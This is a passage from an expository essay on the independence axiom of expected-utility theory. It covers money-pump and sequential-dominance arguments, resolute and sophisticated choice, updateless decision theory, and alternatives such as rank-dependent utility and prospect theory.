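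No money pump so far can exploit the agent who cares only about having some chance of a prize, because mixing makes her indifferent without reversing any of her preferences. The strong version therefore needs extra premises.

Gustafsson exploits her preferences by making the better option slightly worse. Suppose she would still rather have the prize less a penny than nothing. One coin toss gives her either the prize or nothing, and a second gives her either the prize or the prize less a penny. She considers the first toss as good as having the prize for sure. By the rule about worse prizes, she prefers having the prize for sure to the second toss. By transitivity, she must then prefer the first toss to the second, and so prefer an even chance of getting nothing to an even chance of losing a penny. This is a reversal, so the first pump works on her.

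A similar step covers the biconditional version. If she is indifferent between A and B but prefers the mixture containing A to the one containing B, he can make A worse by so little that she still prefers its mixture. She then prefers B to the worsened A, but prefers the mixture containing the worsened A to the one containing B, and he can again exploit the reversal.

Completeness excludes agents who can't rank the two mixtures, and it may be the hardest of the extra premises to defend. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) still thought that arguments of this kind could not establish completeness. His 2022 book offers a money pump against incomplete preferences, but the argument relies on several further principles. One is that if making one option slightly worse doesn't settle a hard choice, there is some way of making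 the other slightly worse that won't settle it either. So the argument with the fewest premises doesn't yield the axiom that the expected-utility theorem needs, and the arguments that do yield it are no stronger than the case for completeness.

### The same conflict without an exploiter

Gustafsson's 2020 paper shows that neither a fee nor an exploiter is necessary. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B if the die shows 1 to 4, and gets C otherwise. She can plan to choose either A or B. Gustafsson's principle of prospect guidance forbids her to follow a plan at any node she can reach if she prefers the prospect of another plan available there.

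A person with the preferences in the main example violates the principle whatever she does. Before the roll, she prefers the plan of choosing B, so she must not follow the plan of choosing A. After a roll of 1 to 4, she prefers A, so she must not choose B. Gustafsson calls this a sequential dominance argument. For the weak version of independence, it requires only prospect guidance and invulnerability.

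The argument has only two premises, but the first requires an agent to respect both her initial ranking of whole plans and her later ranking of what is left of them. Someone who violates independence ranks these differently, so a critic who thinks that only the initial ranking matters will reject that premise.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, separated these demands in a theorem. In the terms used here, it says that dynamic consistency and decision-tree separability, applied to a wide enough range of trees, imply independence. The tree with the die is enough to show why:

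1. Before the roll, the two plans amount to the lotteries pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C. By reduction, she ranks the plans as she would rank these lotteries in a single choice.
2. By dynamic consistency, she carries out the plan she ranked higher. So at the choice node she picks A exactly when she prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C.
3. By separability, she treats that node as an ordinary choice between A and B. So she picks A exactly when she prefers A to B.

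These steps give the independence axiom for this particular C and p. To get it for every C and p, Hammond needs the conditions to hold in every such tree, including trees the agent will never face. If they also hold in trees with several choices in a row, the agent's preferences must form a consistent ranking, and adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond combines separability and reduction into one condition, consequentialism, under which behaviour in a tree should depend only on the results available in it. Hammond (2022) returns to the argument in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* and explicitly includes the part of a tree that remains after each step.

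*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum post, argues that rejecting independence doesn't by itself make an agent inconsistent. Hammond's theorem supports this in one respect, since the conflict arises only when a violator also accepts the other conditions. She has three ways out:

- She can give up dynamic consistency, like the sophisticated bettor, who ranks refusing both offers highest but knows she would not carry it out.
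- She can give up separability and stick to her original plan, which is resolute choice.
- She can give up reduction.

The third way out protects her from both pumps, though few discussions mention it. Suppose the bettor values the tree from the end backwards, as she could with the two-stage horse race. In the Independence Money Pump, refusing the first offer leads to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she values at $333,000. Paying leads to a two-in-three chance of a coin toss that she values at $750,000 before the fee. Applying her rule again gives $250,000, less the fee. She therefore refuses to pay to prevent her own later choice, and takes the million if the die roll allows it. In Allais's case, an agent who values trees this way considers the exchanges worth $2,000, because they improve her position whichever way the coin lands. The drawback, as with the horse race, is that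 she values the same chances differently when they come in a different form.

### Can a sophisticated violator escape?

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, studies people who violate the sure-thing principle and use consistent planning, another name for sophisticated choice. Theorists usually describe such a person as several selves playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi shows that one can instead describe her by a set of conditions on her preferences between decision trees. She can prefer a tree that gives her fewer options later.

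This makes her behaviour understandable, but sophisticated choice, as usually defined, leads her to pay the fee in both of Gustafsson's pumps. A defender might reply that paying is sensible, given what she would do later. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice seems rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they prevent her from keeping the lottery for free.

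One could also add a rule called self-regulation to sophisticated choice. An agent who follows it avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have chosen if she could have picked directly among all the plans. This stops the academic from paying the dean, but it doesn't help in the Independence Money Pump. If the bettor could pick directly, she would plan to refuse both offers. Paying leads to a different result, but so does refusing the first offer, because she would later take the million. The rule counts against both options, so it doesn't require her to refuse.

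### The past, and cases that never happen

Another objection is that separability makes her ignore the past. When the die shows a 4, she remembers that she judged the chance of $3 million to be the best option and turned down the first offer to keep it. The critic sees no reason for her to choose now as if she were being offered a coin toss or $1 million for the first time.

Separability still lets her count a broken promise or a feeling of regret as part of the outcome, though Gustafsson denies that what she could have had instead can count by itself. But a critic doesn't need to redescribe the outcomes. She can say that she preferred the chance of $3 million because of the risk of the whole gamble, and that she is still carrying out the choice she made on that basis. The defender will answer that a 5 or 6 is no longer possible, so the risk it posed is no reason to turn down the million.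 This is the same dispute that the trustees had with the defender of the axiom, except that it now takes place after the court's ruling.

Gustafsson also answers the objection that it is unfair to call someone irrational because of a swindle she will never meet. He replies that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether a person's preferences are rational should not depend on whether an exploiter happens to come along. He does not claim that satisfying the axioms is useful, or that violating them is likely to lead to losses.

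Another limit on the invulnerability premise is that it counts against preferences only when they make a person act irrationally, not whenever they make her poorer. Suppose a billionaire fines everyone whose preferences satisfy independence. VNM agents would lose money, but none of their choices would be irrational, because no plan available to them avoids the fine.

Philosophers disagree about how much such cases can prove. Isaac Levi held that pragmatic arguments are valid when all the choices are made at once, but invalid when the choices are spread over time. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, disputes Levi's reasoning, but also denies that pragmatic arguments show that a constraint is inherently rational. The objection from unlikely cases is stronger against the claim that violators will lose money than against the claim that their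 preferences conflict. The tree with the die contains no swindler, yet the violator's ranking of plans before the roll still conflicts with her choice after it.

The likely losses are limited in any case. *Money pumping* distinguishes two kinds of pump. The first returns the agent to her exact starting point, so an exploiter can repeat it until the agent runs out of money. The second uses up a lottery. Given the other axioms, a violation of independence allows only the second kind, so the exploiter with the die needs a new lottery for each fee, whereas the dean can go on charging the academic.

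A more serious difficulty is that the bettor's $10,000 counts as an avoidable loss only if the plan of refusing both offers was available to her. Gustafsson calls a plan available if she could follow it intentionally, and he stipulates that every plan in his trees is available in this sense. If she can refuse the first offer and then, after a 4, turn down the million as she intended, she can keep her $10,000 without changing her preferences. If she can't, the plan in the first row of the table was never available to her, and it is harder to blame her for not following it. To rule out the first possibility, the defender has to show that turning down the million would be irrational, and that claim depends on separability.

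## Can a violator avoid the loss by keeping to a plan?

The bettor would lose nothing if, after a roll of 1 to 4, she turned down the million as she had planned. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen each defended a way of choosing that lets her do so. Machina held that risks she has already run still matter to her later choices. McClennen held that a rational person can follow her first judgement of the whole plan when she makes later choices. Both give up decision-tree separability, and with it the step that leads her to take the million.

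### Risks already run

When chance rules out part of a decision tree, Hammond discards that part and treats the rest as a new tree. Machina (1989) rejects this step in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. His reason, which Lotito quotes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, is that the agent has "consumed" a risk that did not come true, so the risk is gone but not irrelevant.

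Under his rule, the agent still takes into account outcomes that are no longer possible. Suppose she has a chance p of reaching a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets C. If she reaches the choice, she still compares pA + (1−p)C with pB + (1−p)C, using her original ranking of lotteries, even though C can no longer happen.

In the Independence Money Pump, the bettor pays $10,000 before the die roll because she expects to swap her coin toss for $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4. She can value her options at that point in two ways.

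| Option after a roll of 1 to 4 | Value of what remains | Value of the whole lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |
| Keep the coin toss | $750,000 | $500,000 |

Under separability she uses the middle column and takes the million, but under Machina's rule she uses the last column and keeps the toss. Since she can foresee keeping it, refusing the first offer is worth $500,000 to her and paying is worth $490,000, so she refuses. Machina's rule prevents the loss in every such tree because she makes the same comparison at the later choice as at the start.

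An example of Raiffa's from 1968, which Lotito also describes, shows the rule's drawback. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed amount, while a white ball gives a choice between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Someone announces at 8:55 what she would choose if she drew a white ball, draws one at 9:00, and chooses at 9:05. Her announcement is a choice between 1A and 1B in Allais's problem if orange pays $1 million, and between 2A and 2B if it pays nothing. Raiffa asks whether her choice at 9:05 should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether it should differ from her announcement. Anyone who answers no to both must satisfy independence here.

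For someone with Allais's preferences who would also take the million if there were no urn, the choice depends on how she approaches the decision tree.

| Approach | If orange pays $1 million | If orange pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Announces and takes the million | Announces the gamble, then takes the million |
| Sophisticated | Announces and takes the million | Announces and takes the million |
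| Machina's rule | Announces and takes the million | Announces and takes the gamble |

Under Machina's rule, she answers yes to Raiffa's first question. After drawing a white ball, she has to ask what an orange one would have paid before she knows whether she wants the million. Many people will find that strange, and a defender of separability needs little more than that as an objection. But it follows directly from caring about the risk of the whole gamble, so anyone who thinks that concern is reasonable has already accepted it.

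### Resolute choice

McClennen set out resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to Lotito, McClennen distinguishes three ways an agent can judge her options at a later stage. She can judge them from where she now stands in the decision tree, as continuations of plans she judged at the start, or as a new tree with no history. Separability requires her judgement from where she stands to match the one she would make in the new tree. A resolute agent follows her original judgement of the plans.

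Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's proposals as substantially equivalent, and they do lead to the same choices in these trees. But they describe the agent differently. After a roll of 4, Machina's bettor prefers to keep the coin toss, because her preference depends on the earlier risk. McClennen's resolute agent, as Lotito describes him, may carry out a plan even when he now prefers another option.

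A 1976 example of Hammond's makes this second description look doubtful. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he is myopic, he becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops, but few people should trust themselves to do that. The bettor's case is easier, because the die roll doesn't affect her tastes or self-control.

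Resolute choice also has a practical advantage over sophisticated choice. Suppose the resolute bettor has a sophisticated twin, who pays the $10,000. If the die shows 1 to 4, both hold the coin toss, and if it shows 5 or 6, both have nothing, but the twin is $10,000 poorer either way. The resolute bettor is better off whatever happens, even by the twin's preferences after the roll. *On The Independence Axiom* claims that violators are safe if they either commit themselves or predict their own choices. It is right about commitment in this tree, but the twin pays because she predicts her own choice.

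Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, report that most decision theorists still think rationality requires sophistication. The comparison with the twin doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the option that tempts the resolute bettor after a 4. She is better off than her twin, but she prefers a million to a coin toss, and by that preference she would be even better off if she broke her plan.

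### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps. His examples mostly use cyclic preferences, but his objections also apply to the bettor.

In the simplest version of keeping to a plan, she prefers the million after rolling a 4 but turns it down anyway. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so acting against them is irrational. A defender can say that the plan serves her ends, since following it leaves her better off than she would have been without it. Gustafsson grants that this is a good reason to adopt the plan before the roll, when the alternative is paying $10,000, but after the roll the alternative is a million dollars, which she prefers to what the plan gives her. The best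 reply is to deny that she prefers the million, all things considered, because her considered preference is between whole lotteries. But then she isn't acting against her preference, and the reply is the same as Machina's.

She might instead revise her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she wants the coin toss after a 4. Gustafsson answers that if she has to change her preferences to escape the pump, the original ones still look irrational. He adds that the original tree doesn't include the option of revising them. If it did, the exploiter could penalize revising heavily enough that she would reject it. These objections are convincing against someone who starts with a fixed preference for the million and then replaces it, but they don't apply to Machina's bettor, who never revises her preferences. She has ranked the one-in-three chance of $3 million above the two-in-three chance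 of $1 million from the start.

On a third version, she can no longer depart from the plan once she adopts it. Gustafsson thinks this is wrong about what she is able to do, since a person who has decided to say no can still say yes. Binding oneself is also an extra option that the exploiter could make costly. People do bind themselves, for example by giving a broker instructions they can't withdraw, and that would save the bettor's money in practice. But it doesn't answer the argument against her preferences, which requires only one possible decision tree in which she can't bind herself cheaply.

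The next two versions build the plan into what she wants. She might have a second-order preference for being steadfast, or for not being exploited, that overrides her preference for the million. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to her overall preferences, which should already include any such wish. This corrects the proposal more than it refutes it, because she can accept the point and describe the outcomes in finer detail. She then prefers "the coin toss, having kept to my plan" to "the million, having broken it".

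Gustafsson admits that with such outcomes, some of the trees he relies on may no longer be possible, but he objects to the preference itself. Whatever reasons she had for the plan have lapsed, and merely having adopted it gives her no reason to follow it. Disliking being money-pumped for its own sake wouldn't help her either. Once she has refused to pay, nobody can pump her any more, so the dislike gives her no reason to turn down the million. She can foresee that she will take it, so when she considers paying, she should regard her original lottery as already lost.

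She can reply that she adopted the plan because she cares about the risk of the whole gamble, and that she doesn't value the plan itself. Bradley and Stefánsson hold a related view, that a person may reasonably value chances in themselves and that in the right circumstances this justifies giving up both separability and reduction. The woman with the medical bequest, who still cares after the draw how certain a cure was, could use this defence. It fits the bettor less well, because she cares about the worst possible result.

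Gustafsson would rule out these concerns too, and he acknowledges that limiting what people may rationally prefer departs from a purely formal decision theory. This weakens the money pump considerably, because the argument was attractive for starting from the violator's own preferences, without requiring anyone to decide what she may care about.

In the last version, she follows her plan unless she prefers not to. This doesn't help the bettor, who prefers the million when she judges only what remains. It is more useful to people with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a career in law against one in medicine, and adding a $100 bonus to either wouldn't give him a preference. He gives up a law job with the bonus for a medical job, then gives that up for the same law job without the bonus. Neither trade went against his preferences, but he has lost $100. If rationality required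 him to keep to his plan of becoming a doctor unless he preferred not to, he would have avoided the loss.

Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in the second swap by itself, because the better plan of keeping the bonus is no longer available. But the rule would prevent the loss without ever requiring the agent to act against a preference, which is a good reason to adopt it. If rationality requires the rule, it blocks the money pump for completeness, and the arguments for the stronger versions of independence depend on completeness.

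### Whole plans or what remains?

Some of these disputes are about willpower and ability. The others depend on whether a person's preferences apply to whole plans, as Machina holds, or to what remains of them, as defenders of separability hold.

For a VNM agent, it makes no difference which of them is right, because mixing two lotteries with a third never changes which has the higher expected utility. She can judge her options by what can still happen without departing from her original plan. So the question matters only for people who violate independence, and it's hard to see how a defender of the axiom could use separability against them without assuming much of what is in dispute.

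A difficulty for the whole-plan view is deciding where the plan begins. Suppose that last year the bettor ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything she owned. If she includes that risk in the gamble, every option she now considers has the same worst result. Her rule averages the mean and the worst result, so she ranks these options by their means alone and prefers an even chance of $3 million to a sure million. Almost everyone has run some such risk. If she counts all of hers, then in choices like this she never again prefers the sure million and no longer violates independence.

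She could count only the risks that she considered when she made her plan. But suppose a friend with the same tastes gets an identical coin toss after the die has shown a 4, and someone offers him a million for it. He should sell and she should not, although they face the same possibilities. She may say that their histories justify the difference, but a critic of separability then needs to explain which part of a person's history counts. An agent who judges only the possibilities that remain doesn't need to explain this.

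### Uncertainty about one's place in the world

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai (2009) reached a similar position by considering uncertainty about where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The axiom makes sense for ordinary uncertainty, he says, because only one of the possible worlds is real. Someone who doesn't know which of two places she is in can't reason this way, since both places exist and what happens in one may matter in the other.

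In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you press C. You can't assign a value to "I receive vaccine A" by itself, because whether you want it depends on which vaccine the other receives.

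The example shows that Samuelson's argument from exclusive outcomes does not cover this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't refute the axiom for lotteries over whole worlds. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, each is equally likely to work, and you and the copy press the same button. Pressing A or B then gives an even chance that nobody is immune, while C guarantees that one of you is. An expected-utility maximiser who ranks these results for the pair chooses C. Dai notes that describing the results this way avoids the conflict but makes the probability of being the original irrelevant to the decision.

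In the comments, one reader proposed choosing a whole strategy at once, with the same action in any situations the agent can't tell apart. He also argued that separate possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world will contain agent A or agent B, and each could produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Each agent's goal gets half a unit on average if both work for themselves, and one and a half if each works for the other. Another reader objected that once the coin has landed, nothing an agent does can affect the branch that didn't happen.

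Later in 2009, Dai proposed updateless decision theory. An updateless agent works out which policy, or rule from observations to actions, would have been best before it made any observations. It then does what that policy prescribes, even if another action is best given what it has observed.

The counterfactual mugging problem shows the difference. Omega, who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted you would pay on tails. The coin lands tails. Someone who considers only what can still happen keeps the $100. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying gains an average of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while refusing gains nothing.

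Updateless choice resembles resolute choice, but it doesn't require the agent to have made a plan. An updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the game after the coin toss. Gustafsson's objection that a past decision gives no reason to act therefore doesn't apply directly, though he could still object that heads is no longer possible.

### Does updatelessness undermine expected utility?

In a 2022 comment on LessWrong, Garrabrant called expected-utility maximisation a theoretical mistake. He argued that an agent that would not want to rewrite how it decides must be updateless. For instance, if an agent that keeps the $100 heard of the game before the toss, it would want to turn itself into one that pays. He claimed that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies that, after an observation, one stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation was different.

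This describes the money pumps and Hammond's theorem well, since both depend on separability. It fits Samuelson's argument less well, because that argument concerns a single choice made before any observation. Samuelson assumes that what happens in one branch doesn't affect the value of a result in another, and someone can accept that assumption while still caring about both branches.

An updateless agent gives weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out. It violates independence only if what happens in those worlds also changes how it ranks results in this one. Paying in counterfactual mugging doesn't require this. An agent that pays $100 for the sake of the heads branch can value each dollar there as it would if there were no tails branch, and the $4,950 it expects from this policy is an ordinary expected value.

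Paying does not violate the axiom, even though losing $100 is worse than losing nothing and the agent prefers the policy that includes the loss. The axiom compares mixtures that differ in one component and share the other. These policies differ in both, since paying combines the loss with $10,000 on heads, while refusing combines no loss with nothing on heads.

In the bettor's tree, an updateless agent that maximises expected utility acts as it would if it updated. If it values money in proportion to the amount, it keeps the coin toss both before and after the roll. If it assigns zero utility to getting nothing, and a million has more than half the utility of three million, it plans to take the million and then does so. An updateless agent with the bettor's preferences follows Machina's rule and turns the million down. Garrabrant acknowledged that people normally formulate updateless decision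 theory with expected utility, but he argued that the theory needs only some ranking of the lotteries that policies produce, and that this ranking need not satisfy independence. He is right, but updatelessness does not require the ranking to violate independence either. An agent needs a separate reason to violate it, such as a concern with overall risk or, for Garrabrant, with fairness.

Even an updateless agent with such a reason may seldom get to act on it. If it judges policies from before all its observations, any one decision usually affects only a small part of the total probability. Suppose an agent values a lottery at the chance of the car minus the square of the chance of the vacation. The rest of its policy already gives a 50% chance of the vacation, and the present decision can add at most one percentage point. Adding d to the chance of the vacation increases the penalty by (0.5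 + d)² − 0.5² = d + d². Since d is at most 0.01, the squared term is at most 0.0001, so the agent trades chances of the car and the vacation almost exactly one for one, as does an expected-utility maximiser with u(cash) = 0.5. The two agents choose differently only when the options are nearly equal in value or when the decision affects a large share of the total probability.

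## Which weaker axioms can take its place?

Most theorists who give up independence replace it with a weaker axiom, because preferences that only have to be ordered and continuous can take almost any form. The economist Chris Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, puts the number of alternatives to expected-utility theory in double figures, and most of them relax independence.

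Allais's choices provide a common test. Suppose someone's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. If she maximised expected utility, she would choose 1B over 1A (1.09 to 1) and 2B over 2A (0.20 to 0.11). A rival theory has to explain how a person with these utilities could choose 1A and 2B.

### Smooth preferences and fanning out

When a decision can change the probabilities only slightly, the agent with the parabolas behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, built a general theory on this kind of local agreement. In place of independence he assumes that preferences are smooth, which means that a differentiable function of the probabilities represents them. Near any lottery P, the agent then ranks small changes as an expected-utility maximiser would. The local utility of an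 outcome x is the rate at which the value V of the lottery rises with the probability of x:

U(x; P) = ∂V/∂p(x), calculated at P.

An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utilities at every lottery. The agent with the parabolas ranks lotteries by the chance of the car minus q², where q is the chance of the vacation, so its local utilities are 1 for the car, 0 for the cash and −2q for the vacation. If q is 10%, it accepts another percentage point of risk of the vacation in return for a fifth of a point more chance of the car. If q is 50%, it requires a full point more.

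Machina (1990) explains in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that many results of expected-utility theory survive in this form. An expected-utility maximiser dislikes spreading a gamble's payments further around the same average exactly when her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with smooth preferences dislikes it exactly when all of her local utility functions are concave. She also respects dominance exactly when all of these functions rise with the amount of money. The reasoning is the same as for a curve on a graph, which never falls if its slope is nowhere negative.

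Smoothness alone doesn't explain Allais's choices, because it allows indifference curves of any smooth shape. Machina adds the hypothesis that people become more averse to risk as their lotteries improve. In the triangle, greater aversion to risk means steeper curves, so the curves "fan out" from flat near the bottom right corner, where the worst outcome is likely, to steeper towards the left and the top. With Allais's prizes, the bottom left corner is a certain $1 million, the bottom right is nothing and the top is $5 million. The line from 1A to 1B is at the left of the triangle, where the steep curves favour 1A, while the parallel line from 2A to 2B is at the right, where the flat curves favour 2B.

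Machina's intuition is that what a person might have won affects how much risk she will take. If tickets 12 to 100 pay a million, someone who draws one of tickets 1 to 11 has been unlucky and may not want to risk more. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, she has been lucky and may be willing to gamble.

Fanning out also explains an odd result in measuring utility. An experimenter can trace a person's utility function by asking what certain sum they value as much as a given chance of a large prize, then using the answers as payoffs in further gambles. Under expected utility theory, the curve should be the same whether the experimenter uses a 25% or a 75% chance. Machina reports that higher chances tend to produce higher curves, as fanning out predicts.

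The hypothesis fits other evidence less well. Starmer notes that later evidence is more complicated than fanning out across the whole triangle would predict. The Caltech abstract reports a systematic preference for the reverse of Allais's pattern, which is evidence against fanning out. Smoothness permits that preference too, and the curves of the agent with the parabolas do become steeper towards the worst outcome. Smoothness alone is therefore compatible with nearly any finding, and the hypothesis that gives it predictive content appears to hold only in part of the triangle.

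### Betweenness

Betweenness restricts preferences more tightly. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel 1986) replaces independence with betweenness, which requires every mixture of two lotteries to rank between them, or to be as good as both if they are equally good. The indifference curves are therefore straight but need not be parallel.

Dekel derives a formula by taking the curves one at a time. Choose one indifference curve, ignore the others, and fill the triangle with lines parallel to it. These lines are the indifference curves of some expected-utility maximiser. Let v be the value of the lotteries on the original curve and u(x, v) this imaginary person's utility for outcome x, with the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The value of a lottery is the number v that solves

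p₁u(x₁, v) + p₂u(x₂, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

This looks like expected utility, except that the utility of each outcome depends on how good the whole lottery is.

In weighted utility theory, a special case that Soo Hong Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed in 1979, each outcome has a weight g(x) as well as a utility:

V = Σ p g(x) u(x) / Σ p g(x).

The indifference curves would all meet at one point if extended beyond the triangle. When that point is below and to the left of the triangle, the curves fan out. Starmer doubts that the axiom behind this formula has much intuitive appeal, and presumes that theorists adopted it because it gives a simple function that fits the evidence.

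Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) has a clearer motive. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and disappointing outcomes count for more. The value v of a lottery solves

v = Σ p u(x) − β Σ p (v − u(x)),

where the second sum covers only the outcomes with utility below v. If β is zero, this is expected utility. A β of 1 means that every shortfall counts twice.

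A β of 1 is enough to explain the usual choices in the common-ratio problem with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, even if utility is proportional to money. In the gamble with an 80% chance of 4,000, the only disappointing outcome is winning nothing, so the gamble's value v satisfies v = 3,200 − 0.2v. This makes v about 2,667, so the person takes the certain 3,000. When both chances are divided by four, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 444 and the 25% chance of 3,000 about 429, so she switches to the gamble on the larger prize.

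Allais's own problem requires a much larger β. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, 1B is worth less than 1, the value of 1A, only if β is greater than 9. At β = 10, 1B is worth 0.991, 2A 0.011 and 2B 0.020, so she makes Allais's choices, but only by counting each shortfall eleven times. If the utility of $5 million is only 1.2, any β above 1 is enough. Disappointment, like regret, easily explains the choices of someone who was nearly undecided, but it has to be extreme to explain anyone else's.

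Gul's curves fan out only below the line through the certain million. With β = 10 and the same utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the slope rises from 1 at the bottom right corner to 11 on that line, then falls back to 1 at the top. Above the line, the million itself is a disappointing result. Starmer says that Gul and others proposed such mixed patterns in response to the evidence against uniform fanning out.

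Dekel finds betweenness appealing as a standard for rational choice and also sees practical advantages in it. Equilibria in game theory often require a player to choose at random between equally good moves. A player who considers the random choice worse than either move will refuse to randomize, so there may be no equilibrium. Betweenness rules out that preference. It also guarantees one form of dynamic consistency, a result Dekel credits to Jerry Green.

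But it doesn't protect anyone from Gustafsson's money pump. The pump needs only a reversal like that of the person with a β of 1, and every theory that fits the common-ratio effect allows such a reversal.

### Rank-dependent utility

People may also treat probabilities differently from the expected-utility formula. Starmer cites studies of racetrack betting in which bettors appear oversensitive to the chance of winning on long shots. The simplest theories of this kind, such as Jagdish Handa's in 1977, replace the probability of each outcome with a weight, which can make a better lottery look worse. If the weight of p is p², a sure $100 is worth 100, while an even chance of $101 or $102 is worth 0.25 × 101 + 0.25 × 102 = 50.75, although it always pays more.

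John Quiggin's theory of 1982 avoids this by applying the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The value of the lottery is

u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is her chance of getting it. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², an even chance of $101 or $102 is worth 101 + 0.25 × 1 = 101.25, which is more than 100, as it should be. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

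For Allais's choices, with r(p) = p², the calculation is:

- 1A: 1.
- 1B: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- 2A: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121.
- 2B: r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02.

So she chooses 1A and 2B. In both problems, gambling turns a million into five million on ten tickets, which adds 0.01. It also lowers her chance of winning anything by one percentage point. That drop subtracts 0.0199 when it is from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it is from 11% to 10%.

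The axiom behind the formula is independence restricted to gambles whose payoffs put the states in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the version for Savage's framework the comonotonic sure-thing principle. In the first table of bets on the horse race, horse 2 pays least and horse 3 most under all four bets. Changing the common payment for horse 1 from $3 to $4 leaves that order unchanged, so the preference between f and g must also hold between f′ and g′. Changing it to $0 makes horse 1 the worst result under g₀ instead of the middle one, so the principle no longer applies. Likewise, ticket 1 is the worst ticket to draw under 1B, but under 2A it is better than tickets 12 to 100.

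The bettor from that race, who averages a gamble's mean and its lowest payment, follows a rank-dependent rule. Her r(p) is p/2 for every p below 1, and r(1) = 1. She also counts money at face value, as in Menahem Yaari's version of the theory (1987), where r alone represents attitudes to risk. Unlike r(p) = p², her r jumps at p = 1, so the slightest risk of a worse result lowers a gamble's value abruptly and she violates continuity.

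Rank-dependent indifference curves are generally not straight. With r(p) = p² and the utilities above, the value of a lottery is (1 − p₀)² + p₅², where p₀ is the chance of nothing and p₅ the chance of $5 million. This is the square of the lottery's distance from the bottom right corner, so the indifference curves are arcs of circles centered on that corner. A straight line between two points on an arc runs inside the circle, where lotteries are worse, so she dislikes a random choice between equally good lotteries and violates betweenness. The curves become flatter as one moves right along any horizontal line above the bottom edge, which produces Allais's pattern. They also become flatter as one moves straight up, contrary to Machina's hypothesis.

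The same r(p) = p² can't produce the common-ratio effect. It gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.64 and certainty a weight of 1. Dividing both chances by four gives 20% and 25%, whose weights, 0.04 and 0.0625, are in the same ratio. This holds for any power of p, so fitting both of Allais's effects requires a function that isn't a power of p.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position, and assumes that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. It also gives each probability its own weight, and so has the problem with dominance. The 1979 version handles this by assuming that people spot and discard dominated options before evaluating the rest.

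In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's solution. Their cumulative prospect theory applies one rank-dependent formula to gains and another to losses, working inwards from the largest of each. The weighting function is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so people give too much weight to small chances of extreme results. This can explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. With r(p) = p², by contrast, a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so nobody with that function and ordinary utilities would buy a ticket.

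For gains, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the typical person's value function is the amount raised to the power 0.88, and that the weighting function is

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61).

This assigns weights of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 to chances of 80%, 25% and 20%. The formula predicts the common-ratio choices because 0.26 is a much larger fraction of 0.29 than 0.61 is of 1, the weight of a certain prize. It also predicts the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500.

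With this value function, the theory does not fit Allais's original sums. A 99% chance has a weight of 0.91 and a 10% chance 0.19, which makes 1B worth about 1.49 times as much as the certain million. For the theory to predict a preference for 1A, the utility of $5 million has to be less than about one and a half times that of $1 million, but the value function makes it more than four times as high. One can always choose another value function for large sums, but then the theory fits Allais's problem because it was adjusted to fit.

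### Quadratic and cautious expected utility

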